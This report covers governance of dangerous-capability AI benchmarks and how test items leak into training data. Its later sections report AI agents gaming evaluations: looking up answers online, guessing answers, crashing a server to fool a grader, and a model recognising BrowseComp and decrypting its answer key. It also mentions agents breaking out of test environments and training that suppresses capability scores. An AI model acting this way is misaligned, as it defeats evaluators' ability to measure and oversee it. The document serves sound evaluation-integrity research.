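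One of STREAM's criteria is that a company should describe any notable disagreement over how to interpret its results, which resembles a small record of objections. Another is whether the report explains how the testers created the grading criteria and controlled their quality. A company that used an openly developed suite could meet the second by pointing to the public record, while a company with a lab-internal suite has to describe the work itself, and readers have to trust its description.

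The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice carries more legal weight, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts, with feedback from about a thousand participants. An appendix to its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means the score reflects the ability under test and not a flaw such as a leaked answer. External validity means the result also holds in the real world. Reproducibility means someone who repeats the test gets the same result.

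These requirements fit dangerous-capability evaluations well, but they don't prescribe a benchmark. A company can try to meet them with an internal test suite, but reproducibility will be the hardest requirement to demonstrate as long as the test items stay secret.

### MLCommons and the ISO/IEC standard on benchmarks

The international project closest to this subject is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard in development on what makes a good benchmark and how to build one. It also covers the quality of generative AI systems, including safety evaluation and testers' attempts to make a system misbehave. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, has been contributing to the project and attended the committee's meeting in Sydney in late 2025.

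Two related standards, one on testing AI systems and one on verifying and validating them, already mention MLCommons benchmarks as examples. This gives MLCommons useful publicity, but it doesn't mean that the committee reviewed the test items or that anyone has to use the benchmarks. MLCommons also has an obvious interest in international standards that describe good benchmarks in a way that suits its own. Such interests are normal in standards work, and they are a good reason to have academics and rival benchmark developers on the same committee.

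MLCommons quotes the truism that "standards are made by those in the room". It suggests that people either join the official work through their national standards body or join an MLCommons working group, which doesn't require them to learn the ISO process. The working group is easier for a volunteer, but an objection raised there reaches the standards committee only if MLCommons passes it on.

### The White House framework

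President Trump ordered the first of the two government-backed tests on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers in that time. Under the framework, companies can find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and has no public comment step.

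An official confirmed, without giving details, that the Trump administration had finished its AI framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and the White House later previewed the framework to selected companies. Smaller and open-source developers mostly weren't among them, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the public still couldn't read the framework.

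All of the known outside input came from companies whose models the government would test. On an American standards committee for a safety-related subject, such companies should hold no more than a third of the seats.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 signers from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, ask the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accept that it may have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. They argue that secrecy undermines public trust, favours the largest companies, and leaves Congress to write AI laws without knowing how the government already reviews models. Gold (2026) was the first to report on the protest letter, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

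The signers are right that the framework need not be secret. Its rules on who submits a model, when, and who decides would hardly help a hacker, and the government hasn't classified them. The case for hiding the test items is much stronger, since a cyber task might describe a real vulnerability.

The threshold is somewhere in between. A company that knew the threshold could stop improving its prompts just before the model reached it. But a large company that submits several models will learn roughly where the threshold is from the decisions it gets back, so secrecy would mostly keep the threshold from the public and smaller developers.

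The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order does give the development work to three departments and requires the director to consult other officials, but all of those officials work for the same administration.

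The proposed remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, since people outside the NSA would check the classified work. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they work for the agencies whose benchmark they would assess.

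### DualChem

The chemistry benchmark DualChem came out of a research agreement that Scale AI and the government's testing centre announced in February 2025. FedScoop reports that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and that the government chose chemistry. Scale published the benchmark's results on 28 October 2026.

According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, on subjects including molecular design and synthesis. Its developers wanted to find out how much a novice could gain from a language model alone, and how models handle such ambiguous questions.

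Models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best models about 67%. With 600 questions, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the difference between a typical model and the best ones is probably real. Scores for novices and trained chemists would help readers judge how dangerous a score of 67% is.

In the safeguard results, the models' assessments of how risky a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

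That finding depends on the experts' risk ratings as much as on the models. A few chemists can check whether an answer is correct, but deciding whether a question about a common industrial process is high-risk takes judgement, and a police chemist, a pesticide manufacturer and an arms-control specialist might each rate it differently. The risk ratings would benefit from open comment more than any other part of DualChem. The developers could publish the rating scale with a few harmless examples and still keep all 600 questions secret.

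The partners probably had time for a 60-day comment period, since about 20 months passed between the announcement of their partnership and the release of DualChem. Scale calls the project a possible "blueprint" for benchmarks in other fields, so the next one could still include a comment period. Scale also has an interest in more benchmarks of this kind because it builds testing systems for government and business customers.

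### The procedures compared

In the table, "none known" means that no such step has been reported. An organisation may have done more in private.

| Document or test | Open comment | Comments published | Written answers to objections | Appeal | Numbered versions | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Yes, 60 days | Not planned | None promised | None offered | Marked as initial draft | Method and reporting |
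| NIST SP 2400-801 | Yes, 90 days, still open | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | None known | Marked as initial draft | Method of uplift studies |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Yes, 60 days | Possibly | None promised | None offered | Marked as initial draft | Method |
| NIST zero draft on testing | Yes, on outline and full draft | On the public record | Only at the ISO/IEC stage | Only at the ISO/IEC stage | Successive drafts | Terms and method |
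| International network's guidance | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known | Method |
| STREAM | No, 23 experts consulted | None known | None known | None known | Yes, version 1 | Reporting |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Through national bodies | Shared with national bodies | Yes | Yes, for national bodies | Yes | How to build benchmarks |
| EU Code of Practice | For registered participants | None known | None known | None known | Successive drafts | Method and reporting |
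| White House framework | No, selected companies consulted | None known | None known | None known | None known | Classified test items, threshold and access to models |
| DualChem | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known | Test items |

It's easier to be open about methods, since a manual on sampling error won't help anyone make a weapon. This partly explains the difference between NIST's drafts and the two tests, but not why NIST withholds the comments on a harmless manual. Without a new law or committee, NIST could publish the comments and release the final AI 800-2 with a list of the main objections and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. This would also give the developers of the next DualChem an example to copy.

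Only the ISO/IEC route offers both written answers and an appeal. A standard on how to build benchmarks could in principle require open comment on a benchmark's specification, independent review of its items, and numbered versions. The committee would do more for the credibility of dangerous-capability benchmarks by including these requirements in 42119-8 than by approving any single set of questions.

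### What state laws require

Three American states have laws on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, but they still choose which tests to use.

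New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

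None of the three laws appears to prescribe a benchmark. An auditor in Illinois may therefore have little to compare a company's testing with except the company's own framework and whatever guidance exists by then. California's law leaves room for a consensus standard, because a company's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body approved a specification for dangerous-capability benchmarks, a large developer in California would have to take a public position on it, though the law wouldn't require any particular test.

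## How test items leak and how much that changes scores

A group that develops a benchmark in the open has to decide how many test items to publish, based partly on how items leak and how much a leak changes the score.

### Five routes to the answer

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato sort leaks by which of five routes the information takes to the model. Keeping a set of virology questions and hacking tasks on a computer with no internet connection closes only one of those routes.

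Keeping a test item secret prevents only leaks of the item itself, as when someone posts a virology question and its answer key in a public code repository and the next model trains on them. These leaks include paraphrases and translations, which are harder to catch because filters usually look for runs of matching words. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items.

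A model's training data can also include the document that a question was based on. Someone who writes a question about a failed virus culture may take the answer from a published paper, and hacking tasks often start from a publicly documented flaw. The model may then reproduce the published answer even if the question itself stayed secret. Question writers can make recall harder by asking questions that no single document answers.

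Whether remembering a published answer counts as a leak depends on what the tester claims. A novice who wants to make a known virus gains as much from a model that remembers the right paper as from one that works out the answer, so remembering doesn't inflate the score as a measure of that threat. But if the tester claims that the model can solve laboratory problems nobody has written about, the score is inflated. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior access as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without the claimed ability. Developers should therefore specify whether a remembered answer counts as evidence of the ability their benchmark tests.

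Later publications can also reveal an answer, even if the test question stays secret. To test whether a model can reason its way to a discovery, a biologist might give it only the evidence available in 2023 and ask which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2024 and the model's training data runs to 2025, the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. Similarly, a task to find an unknown flaw in an old program stops measuring discovery once someone publishes the flaw. Testers can use questions that were still open when the training data ended, but they usually have to rely on the developer to tell them that date.

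A question can be new and secret and still follow a pattern the model has seen thousands of times. Many hacking exercises for beginners, for example, use the same login flaw with different company names. A model trained on hundreds of them may solve the next one by repeating the usual steps, then fail when a small change requires it to understand the flaw. Similarly, models that did well on newly written math word problems often failed when testers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers prepare such variants before scoring and report results on both the original questions and the variants.

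Near copies of test items are common in training data, at least in programming. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates, which repeat a test item's text, from semantic duplicates, which restate it in other words. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contained semantic duplicates of 76% of the test items in one programming benchmark, CodeForces, and of all the items in another, MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points. Such duplicates are probably less common for specialised virology questions, because programmers often copy and adapt each other's exercises.

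Finally, the model can find the answer during the test. An agent might search the web for a published solution to a hacking task, or find the answer in a file that the tester forgot to delete. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the web version. Keeping the items out of training data doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Cutting off the internet usually works, but in July 2026 agents broke out of their test environment. This kind of leak happens within a single run, so a benchmark's developer can't rule it out for later users. Whoever runs the test has to read the transcripts and monitor the environment from outside.

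### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model would score 40% on a suite of 200 items if it had seen none of them, but 20 items leaked and it gets 95% of those right. It then correctly answers 72 of the 180 clean items and 19 of the 20 leaked ones, for a total of 91, or 45.5%. The gain of 5.5 points is the leaked share of the suite (10%) times the difference in accuracy between leaked and clean items (55 points).

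Chance also affects the score. With 200 items and an expected score of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. A clean model could therefore score 45.5% with some luck, so nobody would notice the leak from the score alone.

The leak can still change the decision. If the company's danger threshold is 45%, a clean model would reach it by luck about 9% of the time. The same model would reach it about 59% of the time if it had been exposed to the 20 leaked items.

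A larger suite reduces sampling error but not the effect of leakage. With 2,000 items the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, which makes the result look more precise, but if a tenth of the items leaked, leakage still raises the score by 5.5 points.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the model gets 95% of the leaked items right. At 60%, the gain would be only 2 points.

### How many copies it takes

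Researchers can measure how well a model remembers leaked items by deliberately adding them to its training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), using questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and added others 4 to 144 times. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget.

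| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

So reaching the 95% in the worked example would take about 144 copies of each leaked item in these models. With four copies of each, a 10% leak would add only about 1.6 points to the largest model's score.

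Companies train on much more text than this. Llama 3 70B, for instance, had over ten times the efficient amount. When Bordt and colleagues gave their smallest model more text, the gain from 12 copies shrank from 18 points at twice the efficient amount to nothing measurable at 15 times. They also added all the copies during one early stretch of training, then trained the model on a further five times the efficient amount of fresh text. It ended with no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text.

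The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version and added four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain.

But forgetting isn't always complete. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread leaked questions throughout the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using seven times the efficient amount of text for a model that size. Four copies of a question raised accuracy on it by about one point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19 points.

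In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied problems that require a model to write out a whole solution. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped to near the maximum at around 100.

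These models had memorised the solutions without getting better at mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had seen no copies. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved those of lightly contaminated ones. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, so a multiple-choice virology question is probably easier to memorise than one that asks for a full protocol.

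The same project uncovered a bug that made widely used scoring software mark about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong, a larger distortion than most leaks would cause.

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether leakage matters. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), by Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, proposes an explanation in which the amount a model memorises depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test items would improve its predictions of the training text as a whole. On this account, the relevant measure of leakage is the leaked items' share of all the training text rather than the number of copies.

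In the MATH experiment, a hundred copies of the test set came to about 140 million tokens. That was about a fifth of the training text for the smallest model and 2% for the largest, but the same copies would be only about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, put the same leaked items in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger set memorised less. In the smaller set, a single copy of each item was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. Models forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but remembered items from the last quarter better than items spread throughout training.

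A suite of 200 short questions might come to 30,000 tokens, or two billionths of a 15-trillion-token training set. One copy on an obscure web page would probably raise scores very little. Questions that reach the model late in training are a bigger worry, because little new text follows them. They could appear, for example, in the much smaller sets of exercises that companies use to finish a model's training.

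These experiments all used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. Angulo and colleagues cite machine-translation research in which the same kind of leak inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. A leak can therefore change which of two models looks more capable, even if both saw the same items.

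### Answers found during the test

Forgetting offers no protection when an agent looks up the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman (2025) searched the logs of past tests at NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, to see how often this happened (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). AI models scored the transcripts against a list of known ways to cheat, because there were too many to read by hand (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). People then checked the successful cases.

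Agents got the answer from the web in 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix a real bug in a program, they did so in 0.1% of the logs, by looking up a later version of the program that already contained the fix.

Hamin and Edelman give both rates as lower bounds because the AI reviewers may have missed cases. The rates are averages over several models, most of which never succeeded this way. GPT-5 accounted for three of the four Cybench cases and o3 for the other. o3 also accounted for both SWE-bench cases, or 0.4% of its 498 attempts.

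Rates this low hardly affect a score. For a model that solves half of 40 Cybench tasks, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points either way. The rate may well be higher for today's agents, because these logs are from 2025 and the only models that found Cybench answers online were two of the more capable ones at the time. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models whose results it charted tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the challenge.

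Testers can cause such leaks themselves. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

The highest rate in the review, 4.8%, came from a grading error rather than leakage. In CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but some flooded the server with data until it crashed, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Keeping tasks private, as CAISI did with some of those in its version, does not prevent this kind of error.

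### Which way the error goes

In a capability test, leaked items usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. The company may then pay for further tests or add safeguards that it doesn't need. That is wasteful, but less serious than missing a real danger.

A refusal test measures the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, so a leak makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 80% of such requests, but half of the test's requests leaked into its safety training and it refuses all of those. Its score rises to 90%. The measured failure rate falls by half, from 20% to 10%, although the model is no safer against requests that aren't in the test.

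A developer with leaked items can also lower its model's capability score by training the model to refuse those items or answer them wrongly. Companies want high scores on most benchmarks, but on a test of bioweapons skills a low score is more convenient. If the model's true accuracy is 55% and the threshold is 45%, suppressing the answers to 40 of the 200 items lowers the score to 44%, and the model passes. This could happen without bad intent if staff copy questions from a public benchmark into the safety training as examples of what to refuse.

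The leakage experiments make this plausible, although they taught models right answers, not wrong ones. Wei and colleagues found that memorising some items from a benchmark did little or nothing to improve accuracy on the others. On WinoGrande, models even did worse on familiar questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on reworded MATH problems also suggest that training on particular items can change a model's answers to them without much changing its wider ability. A tester who suspects suppression could compare the score with one on reworded or entirely new items.

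Leakage also lets a company explain away a high score by saying that the model had memorised the test. This may be true, but the company should have to show how many items leaked. Suppose the model scores 60% on a 200-item test and the threshold is 45%. Even if the model got every leaked item right, at least 55 items must have leaked for its accuracy on the rest to be below the threshold. If only ten had leaked, it would still have scored 58% on the other 190.

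Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that dropping leaked items to correct a score can make it misleading. Suppose a test has 200 items, half easy and half hard, and the model gets 60% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones right. Its true accuracy is 40%. If 20 hard items leak and the tester drops them, the score on the rest is 42.2%, because easy items now make up more than half of the test. If 20 easy items leak instead, dropping them gives 37.8%, which understates the danger.

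Their alternative is for developers to add some test items to the training data at known rates, which they call spiking. Since the developer knows which of these items the model was trained on, it can use them to calibrate a detector of memorised items. For each item that the model has probably memorised, the developer then replaces the model's answer with an estimate of how the model would have done without memorising it. Ten added items were enough to calibrate simple detectors. Wikipedia passages often worked in place of test items, so a developer wouldn't have to train a model on hazardous questions.

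However, the detectors were barely better than chance at recognising items that appeared once in the training data, and nearly perfect for items that appeared 64 times or more. Only the developer can plant test items in the training data, so the company with the most to gain from a lower score would be correcting its own result. A test by an outsider using fresh, comparable items would be more convincing. If the score stays high on the fresh items, the model hadn't simply memorised the old ones.

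### What published results disclose about leakage

Readers of a published score usually can't tell which of the five routes the tester closed. For *Benchmark Contamination*, two coders who hadn't helped design the study went through 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. In each document, they took the first capability score and looked for eight pieces of information, including the elicitation effort and the controls on each route. The table's percentages cover the 38 documents left after exclusions. The agreement figures cover 29 of these, mainly because they leave out the documents the coders had practised on.

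| Information | Full report | At least a mention | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control on the item itself | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Control on source documents | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Control on later events | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Control on familiar patterns | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Control on answers acquired during the test | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
| Elicitation effort | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |

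The row on acquired answers counts only the 21 documents in which the model had access to something outside itself during the test, so the 5% in that row represents one document. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight pieces of information for the score in question. A system card may cover dozens of tests, which leaves little room for details on each.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The median kappa over all eight pieces of information was 0.21, which is low. When one coder recoded some documents, the kappa between their new and earlier answers was 0.84.

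Some of the low agreement values overstate how much the coders disagreed. When coding for source documents, they gave the same answer for 79% of the documents, but they recorded "absent" so often that chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. They did have a real disagreement about acquired answers, since in ten of the 18 cases that remained after a clarification, they differed on whether the category applied at all.

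One of the researchers settled the disputed cases, and those decisions greatly affected some rows. The share of full reports on acquired answers could have been anywhere between 0% and 45%, depending on how the disputes were settled. For source documents it would have been 0% in any case, so the finding that no document fully covered all five routes is fairly safe. The audit doesn't show how many scores were inflated, because a tester may have taken precautions without reporting them.

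Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score, on which the tester marks every route as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. A benchmark specification could require this form. Outside testers will often have to answer "unknown" for training data because they can't inspect it. That answer is harder to justify for answers acquired during the test, because testers have their own transcripts.

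## Keeping published test items out of training data

Suppose the developers of the virology suite decide that 60 of the 200 questions are harmless enough to publish, so that outsiders can check them and rerun that part of the test. They want people to read these questions without the next model training on them. They can use five protections, starting with those they control and ending with a request to the AI companies. None of the five is strong enough to protect a hazardous question, so the developers shouldn't publish any of those.

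BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, included canary strings in its files. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues advised benchmark authors to encrypt their test files, forbid redistribution in the licence, and refuse to test closed models whose owners won't exclude the data from training. Models have since become able to undo some of these protections themselves.

### Publish the questions without the answers

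The author posts the 60 questions, keeps the answer key on a private server, and scores the answers that users send in. A crawler that collects the page gets only the questions. This prevents the simplest accidental leak, in which a crawler collects a file that contains both the questions and the key.

Anyone who knows the subject can still write the answers. A virologist who needs 20 minutes per question would finish all 60 in 20 hours and might then post the answers on a forum. A company could also pay someone to write answers for a set of training exercises.

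The scoring server can also leak the answer key. Suppose a test has 60 questions, each with one right answer out of five, and the server returns only the total score. A user submits A for every question, then changes the first answer to B. If the total rises, B is right, and if it falls, A was right. If it stays the same, the user tries C and then D, and if neither changes the total, the answer is E. Each question takes at most three changes, so the whole key takes at most 181 submissions, including the first. Limiting users to a few submissions a month slows this down, but someone with several accounts could still do it.

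Since most readers can't check a withheld key, the author should show it to reviewers who had no part in writing it.

### Encrypt the files, even if the password is public

An encrypted file looks like random characters, so a model trained on it learns nothing about the questions. The author can print the password next to the download link, because the purpose is to stop software that collects text automatically. This differs from public-key encryption, in which a second key stays secret. Encrypting the file takes the author five minutes, and decrypting it takes each user a few seconds.

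Encrypting test items with a public password doesn't stop a person from unlocking the file and posting the contents, and it no longer stops a capable agent with internet access from decrypting them. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* describes Anthropic's test of that model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches with encrypted answers. After hundreds of failed searches, the model hypothesized that the question came from a benchmark and went through the known ones until it settled on BrowseComp. It then found the benchmark's source code on GitHub, read how the decryption worked, identified the canary string that served as the key, and decrypted the answers.

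Such cases may be too rare to change the score much on a large benchmark, but they could matter more on a small one. Anthropic found nine more BrowseComp answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached in an unintended way, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For another configuration, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran 11 such questions, and the model still got five right. BrowseComp has more than a thousand questions, but a dangerous-capability suite may have only 60 published ones, so marking nine answers wrong would lower its score by 15 points.

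A benchmark's author can make the test items harder to unlock by keeping the password out of the code repository and emailing it on request. Testers should also block the model's access to the download site during the test.

### Restrict access and write a licence

Gated access requires users to sign in and accept conditions before downloading the files. The big companies' own crawlers should stop at this gate. Anthropic states that its crawler doesn't access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its crawler isn't designed to get around CAPTCHAs or paywalls, or to read password-protected content. Both companies also respect robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what not to collect.

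Questions can reach a company in other ways. OpenAI also trains on Common Crawl and other public datasets, on private datasets from third parties, and, depending on users' settings, on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex. Questions could therefore enter its training data if an approved user uploaded them to a public repository, or if a reviewer pasted one into a personal ChatGPT account to check the wording. The conditions of access should forbid both. The author can also put a different canary string in each approved user's copy to identify whose copy leaked.

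A benchmark's licence can forbid training, redistribution and modified versions. Forbidding modified versions matters because people who translate or tidy up a benchmark often drop the canary string. A licence also gives the author grounds to ask a website to remove a copy, or to complain to a company that trained on one. But it stops only people who read it and care, and the author has to notice a violation before acting on it.

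Gated access also makes a benchmark less open. If the author decides each request case by case, critics may be refused. When the questions are harmless, anyone who gives their name and accepts the conditions should get the files.

### Add a canary string

A canary string is a unique random text that a benchmark's author puts in every file, next to a request that developers not train on the file. It is usually a GUID ("globally unique identifier"), which consists of 122 random bits and six fixed ones, written as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) with hyphens between groups. There are about 5 × 10³⁶ possible strings, so anyone is very unlikely to produce the same one by accident.

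A developer searches its training data for the canary string and drops every document that contains it. The developer doesn't need a copy of the questions, or even to know that the benchmark exists if its author used a string that developers already look for. Many benchmarks therefore include the BIG-bench string. A small virology suite should include it too, along with its own string. Since developers may cut long files into pieces before filtering them, the author should repeat both strings beside every question.

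Removing documents that contain the canary string from training data excludes intact copies of the test file. It misses questions that people copy into a forum without the string, as they normally do when quoting one. A developer that wanted to cheat could also delete the string and keep the rest of the file.

Outsiders can use the string to test whether a model has seen it. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the tester can compare the true string with random ones:

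1. Before publication, the author draws 1,000 strings in the same way, picks one at random for the files, and keeps the other 999 secret.
2. The tester gives the model the same opening words 1,000 times, each time followed by a different string, and records how probable the model finds each one.
3. The tester ranks the strings by probability.

If the model never saw the published string, that string is one of 1,000 similar strings and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable, so ranking first gives p = 0.001. More generally, if k of the random strings are at least as probable as the published one, p = (k + 1)/1,000. With k = 19, p would be 0.02, which is much weaker evidence that the model saw the string.

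The p-value is the chance that a model that never saw the string would produce such a result, not the chance that the suite is clean. It also assumes a single test. A group that checks 30 models for 10 different canaries runs 300 tests and has a 26% chance that at least one unseen string ranks first by luck. The group can reduce this risk by using more random strings.

Many companies don't show users the probabilities this test needs. In that case, an outsider can turn off web search, give the model the first half of the string, and ask for the rest. A blind guess at the last 16 digits would succeed less than once in a billion billion tries, so one correct answer practically proves that the model was trained on the string.

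### What a canary result means

A negative result is weak evidence that a model did not train on the string, because the model may have trained on it without retaining it. This is likely if the string appeared only once or twice. Bordt and Pawelczyk put several kinds of canaries into the training data of small models and found that sequences of random tokens were memorised least well. Sequences of rare tokens were memorised most easily, but even for those, going from one copy to 16 only doubled the measured risk of exposure. A GUID is probably most similar to the random-token sequences. Larger models may memorise more. The BIG-bench string has also been on the web for years, while a new virology suite's string may be on only one page.

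Copies of the questions may also have leaked without the canary string. A developer's canary filter and an outsider's canary test both miss such copies, so a company could filter carefully, pass the test, and still have trained on half the questions.

A positive result shows that the model was trained on text containing the string, but that text may not have included any test items. The BIG-bench team wanted discussions of the benchmark to carry the string too, and bloggers put it in posts about AI evaluation, so a model could learn it from those pages alone. Many benchmarks also share the BIG-bench string, so a model's ability to reproduce it doesn't show which benchmark, if any, was in the training data.

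An author can avoid part of this ambiguity by printing the suite's own string only in the question files. Papers, blog posts and the project's website can carry the shared string instead. If a model then reproduces the suite's own string, its training data most likely included a copy of the files.

### The dispute over Gemini 3

Shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Alice Blair reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that the model could reliably write out the BIG-bench string. Blair took this as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. According to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, Dave Orr then confirmed that Google doesn't filter on the string and instead searches for the benchmarks' contents.

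Blair answered in *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* that Google's method is weaker than filtering by canary string, because it can miss benchmarks that Google didn't think of, blog posts in which a model works through benchmark problems, and conversations about a question, such as ornithologists discussing one about hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger. It looks for the benchmark questions themselves, so it should catch the blog posts and conversations whether or not they include a canary. The commenter called Google's method pretty good but surely not perfect, and would have used both.

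The commenter is right about well-known benchmarks, since most people who quote a question leave out the canary. But the reply doesn't address the first item on Blair's list, because a developer can only search for questions it has. Google may not know about a new virology suite with 60 public questions, and a canary filter protects such a suite better. A developer that uses both methods loses little training data beyond some blog posts about AI evaluation.

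Gemini's output of the canary string is therefore weak evidence that Google trained on test items. If a developer chooses not to filter out documents containing a canary, outsiders can learn almost nothing from seeing its model reproduce the string.

Models from companies other than Google can also reproduce the string. Blair lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as earlier examples, and Claude Opus 4.5 as a recent one. Claude Opus 4.5 is the more surprising case, because Anthropic reports that it filters its training data for this string. Anthropic also found that unusual formatting can get benchmark documents past its filters, and a line break in the middle of the string might be enough.

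### Ask developers to filter for the questions

Most filters look for sequences of words, or of tokens, that a training document shares with a test item. An n-gram is a sequence of n of them. Take a version of the sourdough question:

*The dough rose for four hours in a cold kitchen and stayed dense.*

It has 13 words, and therefore nine sequences of five words ("The dough rose for four", "dough rose for four hours" and so on) and six sequences of eight. Here is what a filter would find in four web pages:

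| Text on the web page | Shared five-word sequences | Shared eight-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| The same sentence with "five hours" | 4 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| "After four hours in an unheated kitchen, the dough was still heavy." | 0 | 0 |
| "La pâte a levé quatre heures dans une cuisine froide et est restée dense." | 0 | 0 |

The paraphrase and the French translation share no long sequence with the original. A developer could search for shorter sequences, but the filter would then remove unrelated pages. For example, "four hours in" appears in the paraphrase and also in many texts that aren't about bread.

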